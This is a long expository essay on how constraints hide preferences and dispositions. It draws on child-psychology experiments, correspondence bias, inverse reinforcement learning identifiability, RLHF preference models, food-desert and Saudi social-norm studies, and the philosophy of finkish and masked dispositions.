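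Jara-Ettinger and colleagues suggest that when several explanations fit, people assume by default that actions are burdensome and outcomes rewarding. That would explain why anyone watching Ines thinks she wants to reach the kitchen rather than to turn left. Observers may well be right, but they did not get this assumption from her behaviour.

### Toys out of reach

Children learn early that a person's choice is weak evidence of what they like if there was hardly anything else to choose. In *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People* (Kushnir, Xu and Wellman, 2010), preschoolers and 20-month-old infants saw a person take five toys of one type from a container. They inferred a preference when random picking was unlikely to produce that result, such as when the person took five frogs from a box with few frogs in it.

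Pesowski, Denison and Friedman (2016), in *Young children infer preferences from a single action*, used stories in which someone took a worse toy instead of a better one. This one action made three- and four-year-olds more likely to say that the person preferred the worse toy. From the age of five, children were less likely to draw that conclusion if a physical barrier had kept the person from the better toy.

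The kind of constraint also mattered. Five- and six-year-olds allowed for physical barriers and ownership, but had difficulty allowing for a person's lack of knowledge. Adults allowed for physical barriers and lack of knowledge, but not for ownership. Pesowski and colleagues conclude that people rely on several specific ideas about constraints rather than a general one. An observer who makes allowances for a broken lift might therefore not do so for a rule against using it.

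The barrier in these stories was new. Amemiya, Heyman and Walker (2024), in *How barriers become invisible*, tested how children reason about a barrier that is always there. They told 133 children aged 5 to 12 three short stories, each about a different girl on her first day at a different school. In the first, the teacher says the girl must pick a toy. A boat is on a short shelf and a plane is on a tall shelf she can't reach, and she takes the boat. The researchers asked whether she liked the boat more than the plane, and why. They counted an answer as correct if the child did not infer a preference and mentioned the shelf.

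When all three girls faced a tall shelf, 38% of the children answered correctly after the first story and 11% after the third. Among those aged 5 to 8, the figure fell from 24% to zero. The children had noticed the barrier, since they correctly answered 99% of the questions about what each girl could reach or what was on the shelf. Tiredness alone does not explain the decline, because other children who first heard about two girls who could reach both toys did significantly better on the third girl.

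In another version, the shelf held only one toy. The researchers expected this to be easier, but just 27% of children answered correctly after the first story, and 27% after the third. Amemiya and colleagues think children who kept hearing about the tall shelf began to consider what the girl could have done about it. Some said she could have asked the teacher for help.

There were only about 33 children in each group, and three stories in one sitting are a poor substitute for a barrier that lasts for years. The effect of age is also uncertain. An earlier analysis of the same children, *The Role of Alternatives in Children's Reasoning about Constrained Choices* (2022), scored the answers differently and found that hearing first about girls with a free choice helped older children more than younger ones. The later analysis found no such difference. If people do stop noticing lasting barriers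 in this way, those barriers both keep a trait from showing and stop observers from wondering whether there is a trait they can't see.

### Stereotypes and stories about effort

Stereotypes can also lead observers to overlook constraints. *Stereotypes Decrease Children's Tendency to Acknowledge Constraints on Choice* reports a study of 246 children aged 5 to 10, who judged choices that either fitted a gender stereotype, such as a girl playing with a doll, or did not. Most of the children treated a stereotypical choice as evidence of a preference even when the person had no alternative. Children aged 5 and 6 ignored constraints about as often for neutral choices as for stereotypical ones, while those aged 9 and 10 ignored them more often for stereotypical ones.

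A child who believes that 80% of girls prefer dolls to trucks may reasonably guess that a girl who has only a doll likes dolls. Watching her play with it should leave that figure at 80%, and the mistake would be to become more confident. But if the child's figure comes from years of seeing girls who had mostly been given dolls, the child has already made that mistake many times.

Stories about determined people have a similar effect on adults. In *Emphasizing others' persistence can promote unwarranted social inferences in children and adults* (Amemiya, Heyman and Walker, 2023), 124 children and 135 American college students heard about two girls and then about a third, Cody, who took a plain ball because a more colourful one was out of reach. The first two girls had jumped for a better toy in some versions but not in others. The table shows how many people said Cody liked the plain ball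 more.

| Who judged | After stories about jumping | After other stories |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 61–71% | 23–42% |
| Adults | 46–53% | 6–9% |

Perhaps people reasoned that Cody had seen the others jump and could have done the same. The researchers therefore gave another 120 students a different ending, in which the better ball was locked in a box and Cody didn't know which key would open it. After stories about jumping, 47–67% still said she preferred the plain ball, compared with 13–20% after the other stories. Whether the jumping had worked made no significant difference. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance and describe the results as exploratory.

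The 6–9% suggests that adults can allow for a barrier almost perfectly, but this may overstate their ability because the ball on the tall shelf was the more attractive one. Someone who assumed that everybody likes colourful balls would have said no without thinking about the shelf.

### Essays written to order

The best-known evidence about adults comes from *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967). In one experiment, 51 students at Duke University read a short exam answer about Castro's Cuba and estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour). Some were told that the writer had been free to take either side, and others that the exam question had dictated the side. A second experiment, with 97 students, used the opening speech of a debate, where the team's adviser had either assigned the side or let the speaker choose.

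In *Correspondence Bias in the Attribution of Political Attitudes*, Nalipay (2017) repeated the first experiment with 145 college students in the Philippines, using essays about a new law on reproductive health. The table gives the average estimates.

| Experiment | Free choice: for / against | Gap | Assigned side: for / against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Harris, exam answer | 59.6 / 17.4 | 42.2 | 44.1 / 22.9 | 21.2 |
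| Jones and Harris, debate speech | 57.7 / 22.9 | 34.8 | 41.3 / 23.7 | 17.6 |
| Nalipay | 54.0 / 33.3 | 20.7 | 52.8 / 31.5 | 21.3 |

If writers argue for whichever side they are given, readers can't infer the writers' own views from the side, so they should attribute the same views to writers assigned to either side. The American students allowed for this about half as much as they should have, and the Filipino students did not allow for it at all, although they knew the sides had been assigned. In the debate experiment, students who read an assigned speech in favour of Castro rated the speaker's freedom at about 2 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom.

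Correspondence bias is the tendency to infer a lasting trait from behaviour that the situation fully explains. People can show this bias even when they know about the constraint. Nalipay cites research that found the bias in Japan, Korea and the United States, though it was weaker in Japan and Korea, and other research that links it to believing coerced confessions.

The readers may have had some reason to treat the assigned essays as evidence of the writers' views, because a writer who hated the assigned side could have refused. But refusals would have to be very common to justify such large gaps. Suppose that 20% of students support Castro, that everyone writes what they believe when free to choose, and that one in ten of those who disagree with an assigned side refuses to write. An assigned essay for Castro then raises the chance that its writer is a supporter from 20% to 22%, and an assigned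 essay against him lowers it to 18%. The gap is about 3 percentage points, compared with 100 when writers choose freely. About four in five of those who disagreed would have to refuse for the gap to reach 50 points.

The experiments on persistence also count against this explanation. People's views on how hard it would have been for Cody to get the better ball were unrelated to whether they thought she preferred the plain one.

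Jones and Harris thought it more likely that readers took a competent argument as a sign that the writer knew the case well and partly believed it. They tried to rule this out in a third experiment, in which 125 male students listened to recorded speeches for or against racial segregation. The students were told that the speaker had been given a list of ready-made arguments, so a fluent speech should have been weaker evidence of belief. Their estimates of the speaker's own view still followed the side of the speech, whether or not the speaker had chosen it.

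Part of the gap may come from how the researchers asked. The scale had no "I can't tell" option, so readers who had learned nothing from the essay still had to give a number, and the essay was the most obvious thing to base it on. The averages also hide a lot of disagreement. When the exam question required a defence of Castro, the estimates had a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with about 4 or less in the other groups. Some readers discounted the essay almost entirely, while others took it as the writer's real opinion.

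### Strong situations

Personality should predict behaviour less well when circumstances determine it. Meyer, Kelly and Bowling (2018) describe a strong situation as one that gives people unmistakable cues about what to do, and a weak situation as one that leaves them to decide. They note that psychologists often treat it as a truism that traits predict behaviour only in weak situations, and that many studies support the general idea. Cooper and Withey (2009), in *The Strong Situation Hypothesis*, traced the claim to its origins and found a gap between it and the evidence.

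The meta-analysis of conscientiousness in tightly constrained occupations is consistent with the claim, but people are not assigned to occupations at random. If nuclear plants hire only careful technicians, conscientiousness will predict little among them no matter how much freedom they have, so an analysis has to correct for who gets hired.

Observers can also easily mistake behaviour that varies little for behaviour that traits don't predict. Suppose careful employees in a relaxed office arrive on average 20 minutes earlier than careless ones, and each person's arrival time varies by about 20 minutes from day to day. A strict manager might reduce both figures to one minute. Everyone would then seem equally punctual, but an observer with an accurate clock could tell careful employees from careless ones as easily as before. Strictness makes the trait harder to detect only if it shrinks the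 difference between people proportionally more than the daily variation.

Disobedience in a strong situation can reveal a lot about a person, although obedience reveals little. In the debate experiment, some students read a speech that gave both sides equal weight although the adviser had assigned the speaker one side. The students took the instruction into account, giving an average rating of 33 to speakers who had hedged when told to defend Castro and about 40 to those who had hedged when told to criticise him.

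Even so, the students seem to have given the instruction too little weight. Speakers who had obeyed an order to criticise Castro received an average rating of about 24, meaning the students thought them more hostile to him than speakers who had resisted an order to defend him. If nearly everyone obeys an order to criticise and mainly opponents resist an order to defend, the speakers who resisted should have seemed more hostile. However, only seven students judged those speakers, so their average rating is rough.

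## Changing the circumstances or asking the person

Ruth's neighbour could take notes for another forty years without learning how she would drink if the island had rum. To find out, someone has to bring rum or ask her. Bringing rum reveals her earlier disposition only if the rum doesn't change it. Asking works only if Ruth knows the answer, gives it honestly and would act on it.

### A second house for Ines

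Ines turns left into her kitchen 73% of the time and right into her study the rest. Her record in that house could not show whether she likes being in the kitchen or just likes turning left. Let x be how much more she enjoys turning left than turning right, and y how much more she enjoys an hour in the kitchen than an hour in the study. Since she turns left equally often from both rooms, the equations for a noisy planner reduce to

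ln(odds of turning left) = x + βy,

where β is her discount factor, 0.5. Odds of 73 to 27 have a logarithm of 1, so x + 0.5y = 1. She may like only the kitchen (x = 0, y = 2), only the left turn (x = 1, y = 0), or some mixture of the two.

If builders swap the rooms, turning left leads to the study, and the logarithm becomes x − 0.5y. The observer now has two equations for two unknowns.

| How often she turns left after the swap | x (left turn) | y (kitchen) |
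|---|---|---|
| 27% | 0 | 2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 73% | 1 | 0 |

Only a constant remains open, as it always does.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that two environments are enough in general, provided their dynamics differ sufficiently. Behaviour in one environment leaves one number free for each state, as in Ines's first house. A second environment supplies more equations that the same reward function must satisfy. A change in patience can also supply them. If β rose to 0.9 in the first house, the logarithm would be x + 0.9y, giving a second equation.

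The second record can also show that the model is wrong. If Ines turned left 60% of the time from the kitchen and 30% from the study after the swap, no reward function would fit her behaviour in both houses. Either she doesn't plan the way the equations assume, or her preferences changed between the two records.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show how to check the condition by calculating the rank of a matrix built from the dynamics and discount factors of the two environments. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2n − 1, meaning that 2n − 1 of the matrix's columns are linearly independent. For Ines's two rooms the required rank is 3, and the matrix for the original and swapped houses has that rank.

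Some preferences can stay hidden however many environments the observer adds. Suppose sunshine makes every hour more pleasant for Ines, whichever room she is in. The sun comes out whatever she does, so this pleasure never affects which room she chooses. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is not identifiable, even up to a constant, if the state includes a variable like the weather that, in every observed environment, changes regardless of what the person does. To learn how much Ines likes sunshine, an observer would have to watch her make a choice that affects how much she gets, such as choosing between a sunny town and a rainy one. A robot that only helps her choose rooms doesn't need to know this. Rolland and colleagues also work out when a reward that fits two environments is good enough for a third, even though it isn't unique.

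These theorems assume that several "experts" share one reward function, which is a much safer assumption for copies of a robot than for people. An observer who treated Ruth before the ship and Karl after it as evidence of the same preferences would conclude that Ruth takes a sip and leaves the rest. With people, it is better to watch the same person in both environments.

### How different is different enough

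The rank test gives a yes or a no, but a yes can be of very little use. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) give an example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, retold here with a courier who spends each night in one of two towns, one inland and one on the coast. He prefers the coast, but his first employer ignores his requests and sends him inland three nights out of four. He therefore fills in the request form at random, as would a courier who preferred to be inland.

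A second employer sends him inland one night in four and also ignores requests, except that asking to stay when he is inland raises his chance of staying by one percentage point. The two employers now pass the rank test. But if a night on the coast is worth 1 more to him than a night inland, and his discount factor is 0.9, he will ask to stay inland about 49.8% of the time, compared with about 50.2% for someone with the opposite preference. An observer would need more than 100,000 requests to tell the two apart with 95% accuracy.

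With fewer, the observer may well conclude that he likes being inland. That reward fits the first record perfectly and the second almost perfectly. If he then moves to a firm where the place people sleep depends on what they request, a plan based on that reward will send him to the wrong town.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes or no with an angle between the two environments, calculated from their dynamics. At 0 degrees the second environment leaves open some of the same differences in reward as the first, and as the angle grows the two sets of open questions overlap less. The worst-case loss in a new environment is at most proportional to

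misfit / sin²(θ/2),

where the misfit is how far the observed behaviour falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and θ is the angle. Cutting the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes this bound about 90 times larger. In simulations, the researchers had agents cross a grid with a north wind and a grid with an east wind. Stronger winds made the two grids more different, and the rewards learned from them worked better in new grids.

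Under the same theory, a reward learned in only one environment will still work reasonably well in another if the dynamics are close enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour caution that the constants in their bounds tend to be large, and that the bounds describe the worst case.

### Choosing which environment to try next

An experimenter who can pick the environment wants to learn as much as possible from each demonstration. Villin and colleagues propose a method for a learner with a fixed list of environments with known dynamics. In each round, the learner picks an environment, a person acts in it, and the learner updates its estimate of the person's reward.

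The learner's early estimates are too rough to show which environments would be informative, so it begins with a warm-up in which it goes through the whole list in order, as many times as necessary. After each round, it looks for the reward that would lead a noisy planner to encounter each feature of the environment, such as a particular square, as often as the person did.

It then calculates how much information each environment offers about each aspect of the reward, measured by how much the person's behaviour there would change if that aspect changed slightly. For the reward inside a locked room, this measure is zero.

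What matters for the next choice is information relative to what the learner already has, which Villin and colleagues call the information gain. Imagine that the learner has 40 units of information about how much Ines likes the kitchen and 2 about how much she likes the third room. One house would add 5 units about the kitchen, a gain of 5/40, or 0.125. Another would add just 1 unit about the third room, but its gain is 1/2. The learner therefore picks the second house, and goes on picking it until it has 8 units about the third room, at which point the two gains are equal. (In the full method, the unknowns overlap and the ratio becomes a calculation with matrices.)

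After the warm-up, the bound on the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds, apart from logarithmic factors, so ten times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. A longer list of environments lengthens the warm-up but doesn't slow this later progress. Cycling through the list has a weaker guarantee, because the learner keeps returning to environments from which it can learn little more.

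Villin and colleagues tested the method on sets of 100 random mazes, each with 49 squares and up to three goals worth reaching. A version with no warm-up did as well after 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did after 100. The version with a warm-up, which is the one the theorem covers, caught up after about 60. Choosing environments made no difference when all of them revealed the same things, and it helped most when a few were very different from the rest.

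The learner often picked mazes in which walls blocked every goal. A noisy planner that can't reach any goal wanders at random, which shows that it doesn't prefer any ordinary square to another. Blocking an option hides how much someone wants it, but can make their other preferences easier to see.

The demonstrators in these tests were simulated planners that behaved exactly as the learner assumed and kept the same reward function in all hundred mazes. Real people get bored, learn and make mistakes. Even with perfect demonstrators, the learner cannot discover an aspect of the reward that affects behaviour in none of the listed environments. If that aspect matters in a new environment, more demonstrations in the listed ones will not reduce the resulting error.

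A system may have to act anyway. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. The first group picks any reward that fits the behaviour, though it may be the wrong one. The second group chooses the plan whose largest possible loss is smallest. For the robot placing Ines's desk, that means choosing the kitchen, which loses 8 an hour if she would have loved the third room, whereas the third room loses 12 an hour if she hates it. The third group averages over all the rewards that fit, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

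Lazzati and Metelli show that giving every reward within fixed limits the same weight is not neutral, because it makes some kinds of behaviour more likely than others before anyone has observed anything. They propose weights that treat every possible behaviour equally. This is a more principled default, though it still contains no information about Ines.

### Close calls reveal more than easy ones

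An environment may offer every option and still reveal nothing, because nearly everyone would choose the same one. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, consider an emergency doctor who must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let q be the probability that a patient is having one. Let c be the cost of treating someone who isn't, and 1 − c the cost of failing to treat someone who is. Treating has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating has an expected cost of q(1 − c). The doctor should therefore treat whenever

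q ≥ c.

A cautious doctor with c = 0.1 and a more reluctant one with c = 0.4 make the same decision about every patient whose probability is below 10% or at least 40%. They differ only on patients in between, much as two people with different tempers react differently only to moderate provocation. If tests showed with certainty who was having a heart attack, both doctors would treat exactly those patients, and their records would be identical however many patients they saw.

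This approach, inverse decision theory, infers how someone weighs different mistakes from decisions made under uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell prove that an observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how common patients near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p = 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the observer needs 738. With no uncertain cases p is zero, and no method works. Apart from a constant factor, nothing can improve on these numbers.

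A doctor who looks only at blood pressure and heart rate will misjudge some patients, but an observer who knows the doctor uses only those measurements can still recover c with the same formula. An observer who doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses has to see many more decisions, and some further conditions must hold. In every case, the observer has to know how the available evidence relates to the patients' true condition. Laidlaw and Russell also assume that doctors minimise expected cost, and they acknowledge that real people often don't.

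Someone trying to expose a hidden preference may therefore learn less from giving people more options or better information than from giving them a hard choice. For example, a government's treatment of travellers who have symptoms but no test result would show how it weighs liberty against public health, whereas quarantining only travellers who test positive does not.

### New supermarkets in food deserts

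Outside simulations, researchers mostly have to wait for somebody to change people's circumstances. In the United States, poorer neighbourhoods have fewer supermarkets, and many people have argued that these "food deserts" keep residents from eating well. If so, residents might want healthier food than their purchases suggest.

Allcott, Diamond and colleagues (2019), in *Food Deserts and the Causes of Nutritional Inequality*, tested this with purchase records from a panel of about 61,000 households a year. They scored each household's groceries for healthiness, and the top quarter of households by income scored 0.56 standard deviations higher than the bottom quarter. Between 2004 and 2016, 6,721 supermarkets opened across the country, more than 1,000 of them in former food deserts, according to an article by members of the research team, *Eliminating Food Deserts Won’t Help Poorer Americans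 Eat Healthier* (Route Fifty, 2019). The researchers compared each household's purchases before and after a supermarket opened nearby.

People did use the new shops. Within a year, chains that had opened a store within a ten-minute drive gained about two extra dollars of every hundred that nearby households spent on groceries, and closer to three in food deserts. But the groceries became hardly any healthier. The data rule out a rise of more than about 0.02 standard deviations overall, or 0.05 in food deserts. Poorer households had on average 0.44 fewer supermarkets in their zip code than richer ones, so the most that local access could explain was

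0.02 × 0.44 / 0.56,

or about 1.5% of the gap in healthiness.

Allcott and colleagues found that households in zip codes without a supermarket already bought 85% of their groceries at supermarkets. Americans make 90% of their shopping trips by car and travel 5.2 miles on average to shop, or nearly 7 miles if they live in food deserts. The new shops mostly took business from other supermarkets. For most households, then, the opening shortened the drive but added few options, so their purchases afterwards don't show that they lack a taste for healthy food.

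The result is good evidence that a lack of nearby supermarkets was not hiding a widespread taste for healthier food, because most residents had already been shopping at supermarkets. It is much weaker evidence about people who had been unable to reach one. A household without a car might have changed its diet completely, but if such households were rare, the average would barely have changed.

Other circumstances could still matter. Allcott and colleagues estimated a model of demand and used it to simulate giving poorer households the same products and prices as richer ones. This closed about 10% of the gap in how healthy their groceries were. The other 90% came from differences in demand, which reflect more than taste. Education accounted for about a fifth of the differences in preferences between income groups, and knowledge of nutrition for another 14%. The model also predicts that a subsidy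 for healthy food, costing about $11 billion a year, would lead poorer households to buy groceries as healthy as those of richer ones. If that is right, poorer households are disposed to shop healthily at prices they have never faced.

### Saudi men and their neighbours' opinions

*Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) describes an experiment in Saudi Arabia that changed what people knew without changing their options. In 2018, few married women there worked outside the home, and husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives did. The researchers recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, who attended sessions with others from the same area. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three quarters underestimated how many others in their session had agreed.

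The researchers told a randomly chosen half of the men the true number. At the end, every man could either take an online gift card or sign his wife up for a job-matching app. Of those who had not heard the number, 23% chose the app, compared with 32% of those who had. The whole increase came from men who had underestimated their neighbours' support.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again.

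| What the man reported about his wife | Not told the number | Told the number |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a job outside the home | 6% | 16% |
| Had an interview for one | 1% | 6% |

The study was too small to detect a change in how many wives actually had jobs.

These results fit a masked trait well. Some men were willing to help their wives look for work if they thought other men approved, but a mistaken belief about other men hid this willingness. Like the experiments with randomised advice, the comparison doesn't identify which men they were. The share of men who would choose the app only after hearing the information is 9% if nobody reacted against it, but could be as high as 32% if some did.

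The alternative is that the number changed the men's own opinions. Bursztyn and colleagues did not ask for those opinions again, so they could not check this directly. But the effect was the same size among men who had supported women working from the start and so had no need to change their minds. For the 65 men who had been opposed, the estimated effect was similar but too uncertain to interpret.

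A second experiment gave the information to women. A survey company offered about 300 female job-seekers a day's work, either telephoning people from home or interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. It told a random group of the women that 82% of young married men in a national survey supported women working outside the home. The share who chose the malls was 33% among women who heard this and 18% among those who did not.

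The food desert and Saudi studies both removed a possible obstacle, but only the Saudi researchers had evidence beforehand that theirs was holding many people back. They had asked the men for their own views and for their guesses about their neighbours' views.

### Whether people give honest answers

The 87% would be unreliable if the men had said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. Bursztyn and colleagues checked this with a list experiment in a national survey of about 1,500 men. One group sees a list of statements on controversial subjects and reports only how many they agree with. Another group sees the same list plus the statement about women's work. If the averages are, for example, 2.1 and 2.9, then 80% of people agree with the added statement, and nobody has had to reveal their own opinion of it.

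This method gave 80% support, compared with 82% when researchers asked directly, so there was little sign that men were exaggerating. In an earlier survey, from 2010 and 2011, a similar share of Saudi men (77%) were in favour. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's work. The pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family, so agreement with one statement doesn't settle what someone thinks about a subject.

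Like the doctor's coin toss on Ruth's island, a list experiment protects people by hiding their individual answers, so it shows only what share of the population has a trait.

Researchers may also ask the wrong question, even if people answer it honestly. Most of the men who agreed that women should be allowed to work chose the gift card over the app. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, since a man can support women's right to work while his own wife doesn't want to, or he may just want the gift card. But a prediction of sign-ups based on the 87% would have been too high by more than 60 percentage points.

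### Choices between imaginary options

A researcher can get closer to behaviour by describing a situation and asking people what they would choose. Economists call the answers stated preferences, as opposed to revealed preferences, which they infer from actual choices. For example, the economists Matthew Wiswall and Basit Zafar asked university students to choose between hypothetical jobs.

Records of the jobs people hold don't show which offers they turned down or which jobs they were never offered, so researchers usually don't know what options people had. In a hypothetical choice, the researcher sets the options. Suppose a student prefers a job paying $50,000 with flexible hours to one paying $52,000 with fixed hours, but switches when the second job pays $55,000. Flexible hours are worth between $2,000 and $5,000 a year to her. More questions would narrow the range, and she can answer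 them without having held either kind of job. The researcher can also ask about combinations of pay and hours that no employer offers.

The obvious weakness of imaginary choices is that they have no real consequences. Hypothetical bias is the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the consequences are real. In a familiar form of it, people say they would pay more for something than they actually pay.

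Survey researchers can reduce the bias by warning people about it before asking, by counting only the answers people say they are confident in, or by telling people that one of their choices, picked at random, will be carried out. The last method is the most direct, but it works only for options the researcher can supply, and masked preferences often concern things the researcher cannot provide. The gift card in Riyadh served a similar purpose, since each man who chose the app gave up the card.

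Even when a choice is real, some people don't carry it out. In the experiment with female job-seekers, 18% of those without the information chose the mall job and 15% turned up to do it. With the information, 33% chose it and 26% turned up. In both groups, about four in five of those who chose the job turned up. The information had a smaller effect on turning up (11 percentage points) than on choosing (15), so a study that measured only choices would have somewhat overstated its effect. These women knew the job was real and would start soon, so they had more reason to think carefully than people answering a question about a job that doesn't exist.

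### Comparisons that train AI systems

Developers of AI systems also ask people to choose between options they will not experience. In a common form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person sees two short clips of behaviour, or two pieces of text, and picks the better one. The system then fits a reward function to these choices.

Learning preferences from people's answers requires a model of how people answer. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) found that nearly all recent work used a model in which people add up the rewards within each of two clips and usually choose the clip with the higher total, with some randomness. In this model, the probability of each answer depends only on the difference between the two totals.

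In one example, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall that it hasn't hit yet, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total reward because nothing bad has happened in it so far, but most people would presumably prefer the second. A system that assumed people choose by adding up the rewards in each clip would have to infer that they liked the scrape.

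Knox and colleagues suggest that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Driving at the wall therefore has high regret and swerving away has low regret. The researchers collected people's comparisons of behaviour in a simple grid world, and the regret model predicted those comparisons better. Rewards learned with the model also led to behaviour that suited people's preferences better.

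They prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret are enough to recover a reward function with the same best plans as the true one. Comparisons based on total reward don't guarantee this. For example, when tasks can vary in length, one person might lose 1 for every step before a task is finished, while another gains 1. If all clips are ten steps long, the second person's total is 20 higher for both clips in every comparison, so the two people give the same answers with the same probabilities, however many clips they compare. Yet the first person wants to finish as soon as possible, and the second wants never to finish.

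The regret model makes its own demanding assumption, that people can recognise a good decision. This is reasonable when the decision involves a car and a wall, but less so when someone compares two medical treatments or two long computer programs in a field they don't know.

### When people do not know the answer

Asking is likely to work best when something external stops people from acting, but they have enough experience to say what they would do otherwise. The Saudi men could report an opinion they already had. A patient turned away by a dialysis clinic knows that she wanted to go there, and a driver whose hire car can't go faster than 90 km/h may well remember driving faster in other cars. In these cases, asking is also much easier than changing the circumstances.

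Other questions concern something the person has never encountered. Ines may know that she loves pianos and hates spiders, but not know which of them is in the third room. A better description of the room would help her, but it wouldn't help someone who knows exactly what is on offer and doesn't know how much she would like it.

Describing a choice to someone has limits too. Laidlaw and Russell mention the description-experience gap, the finding that people choose differently when they read about the odds than when they learn them by experience. They suggest that abstract comparisons may be hard to judge, and see this as a reason to prefer observing decisions. But their method needs people to face the decision first, so it can't replace asking about circumstances that have not yet arisen.

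People can also mispredict their own behaviour even when they know the facts. The naïve gym member knew the price, the effort and the results. If the coach had asked her before she joined whether she would exercise, she would sincerely have said yes. Her answer would have been right about what she wanted at the time but wrong about what she would do.

On the island, the doctor could ask Ruth and Karl whether they would drink heavily if there were rum. Neither has ever tasted alcohol, so both would be guessing. If both said no, their answers would not help the doctor tell them apart.

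## Whether the trait was hidden, altered or never there

Suppose the ship lands and Ruth starts drinking heavily. Her neighbour may conclude that she had the inclination for forty years but no rum, although the rum may have given her the inclination. If she takes a sip and leaves the rest, the neighbour may conclude that she never had the inclination, although she might have had it at twenty and lost it through years without drink.

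| Ruth before the ship | Her record so far | When the rum arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Is inclined to drink, but has never had the chance | Drinks water | Drinks heavily |
| Is inclined to drink, but the sight of the drunken sailors who bring the rum will put her off | Drinks water | Takes a sip |
| Was inclined to drink when young, but lost the inclination over the dry years | Drinks water | Takes a sip |
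| Has no inclination to drink, but will acquire one from the rum | Drinks water | Drinks heavily |

The ship's arrival rules out two of the four rows, but the other two remain possible. If the doctor only wants to know how much Ruth will drink next month, that may be enough. It is not enough for choosing a remedy, because strict rationing in the first weeks could stop Ruth from acquiring an inclination but would only frustrate her if she already had one. It is also not enough to tell whether the dry years deprived her of something.

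### Wires, glasses and poisons

A glass at the back of a cupboard is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers long explained such claims with the simple conditional analysis. Under this analysis, as Lewis (1997) states it in *Finkish Dispositions*, a thing is disposed to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r if it underwent s. A fragile glass would break if struck, and an irascible man would get angry if provoked. Describing someone's disposition as a list of circumstances, each paired with a behaviour, applies the same idea to every circumstance.

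The philosopher C. B. Martin gave a counterexample to the view that a thing has a disposition exactly when it would respond in the relevant way if tested. A wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. Martin imagined a device, the electro-fink, that cuts the current in a live wire whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire would not conduct if touched, yet it is live as long as nothing touches it. Lewis remarks that a fast circuit breaker would do this. In the opposite setting, the device makes a dead wire live on contact, so the wire would conduct if touched, although it is dead until then.

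A disposition is finkish if the test that should reveal it destroys it first, and the lack of a disposition is finkish if the test supplies it. Ruth's inclination is finkish if the rum's arrival brings the sight that puts her off. If the rum gives her the inclination, her earlier lack of one loosely resembles Martin's dead wire. The resemblance is loose because the wire changes at once, while a person may take months to acquire a drinking habit.

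Some things keep a disposition from showing without changing it. Johnston, in *How To Speak of The Colors*, describes a fragile glass cup with packing inside it. When such a cup shatters, a few bonds break, the cup deforms, and then many more bonds break. The packing stops the cup from deforming, so it survives a knock. Johnston says the packing masks the cup's fragility. Bird (2004), in *Antidotes all the way down?*, calls this kind of interference an antidote, after drugs that leave a poison unchanged but change the body so that the poison doesn't kill.

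Ruth's island masks her inclination in a wider sense of "mask". Packing protects a cup when someone strikes it, whereas nothing on the island triggers Ruth's inclination. A drinker whose family keeps her sober in a town full of bars is closer to the packed cup.

With people, it can be hard to tell a fink from a mask. Bird's example is an irascible man who believes that anger is a sin. If he takes a fast-acting drug at the first provocation and becomes placid, his irascibility is finkish. If he bites his tongue, he remains irascible but stops himself from showing it. A companion who notices only that he says nothing cannot tell whether he was irascible to begin with or, if he was, which method he used.

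### Lewis's repair

Lewis thought a better conditional could deal with finks. Roughly, a glass is disposed to break when struck if it has some intrinsic property B such that, if it were struck and kept B for long enough, the blow and B would together cause it to break. An intrinsic property is one that a thing has regardless of its surroundings.

He imagined a sorcerer who is fond of one glass and stands ready to toughen it by magic the instant anything hits it. The glass would not break if struck. But it is identical to every other glass from the same production line, and it would break if it were struck and kept its present structure. So it is fragile, as most people would say. We can likewise ask whether there was something about Ruth, the day before the ship came, that would have led her to drink if it had lasted.

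The packed cup is a harder case for Lewis's condition. It seems as fragile as it was without packing, but when someone strikes it, it keeps its structure and doesn't break, so it fails the condition. Lewis blamed a careless description of the stimulus. A poison is a substance disposed to kill people who swallow it without its antidote, and likewise a fragile glass is one disposed to break if struck without packing. He suspected that the disagreement was only about how to formulate the analysis.

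The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) points out a tension in this reply. Lewis used the sorcerer to argue that things alike in themselves have the same dispositions. An identical cup with no packing is certainly disposed to break when struck, so by that argument the packed cup should be too.

Bird doubts that anyone could finish the list of exceptions, and argues that the longer description would explain less. Suppose "poisonous" meant "disposed to kill in the absence of any antidote to any poison". Dimercaprol is an antidote to arsenic but does nothing against snake venom. If a man took dimercaprol and then died of a cobra bite, his body contained an antidote to a poison, so the venom's being poisonous in this sense could not explain his death.

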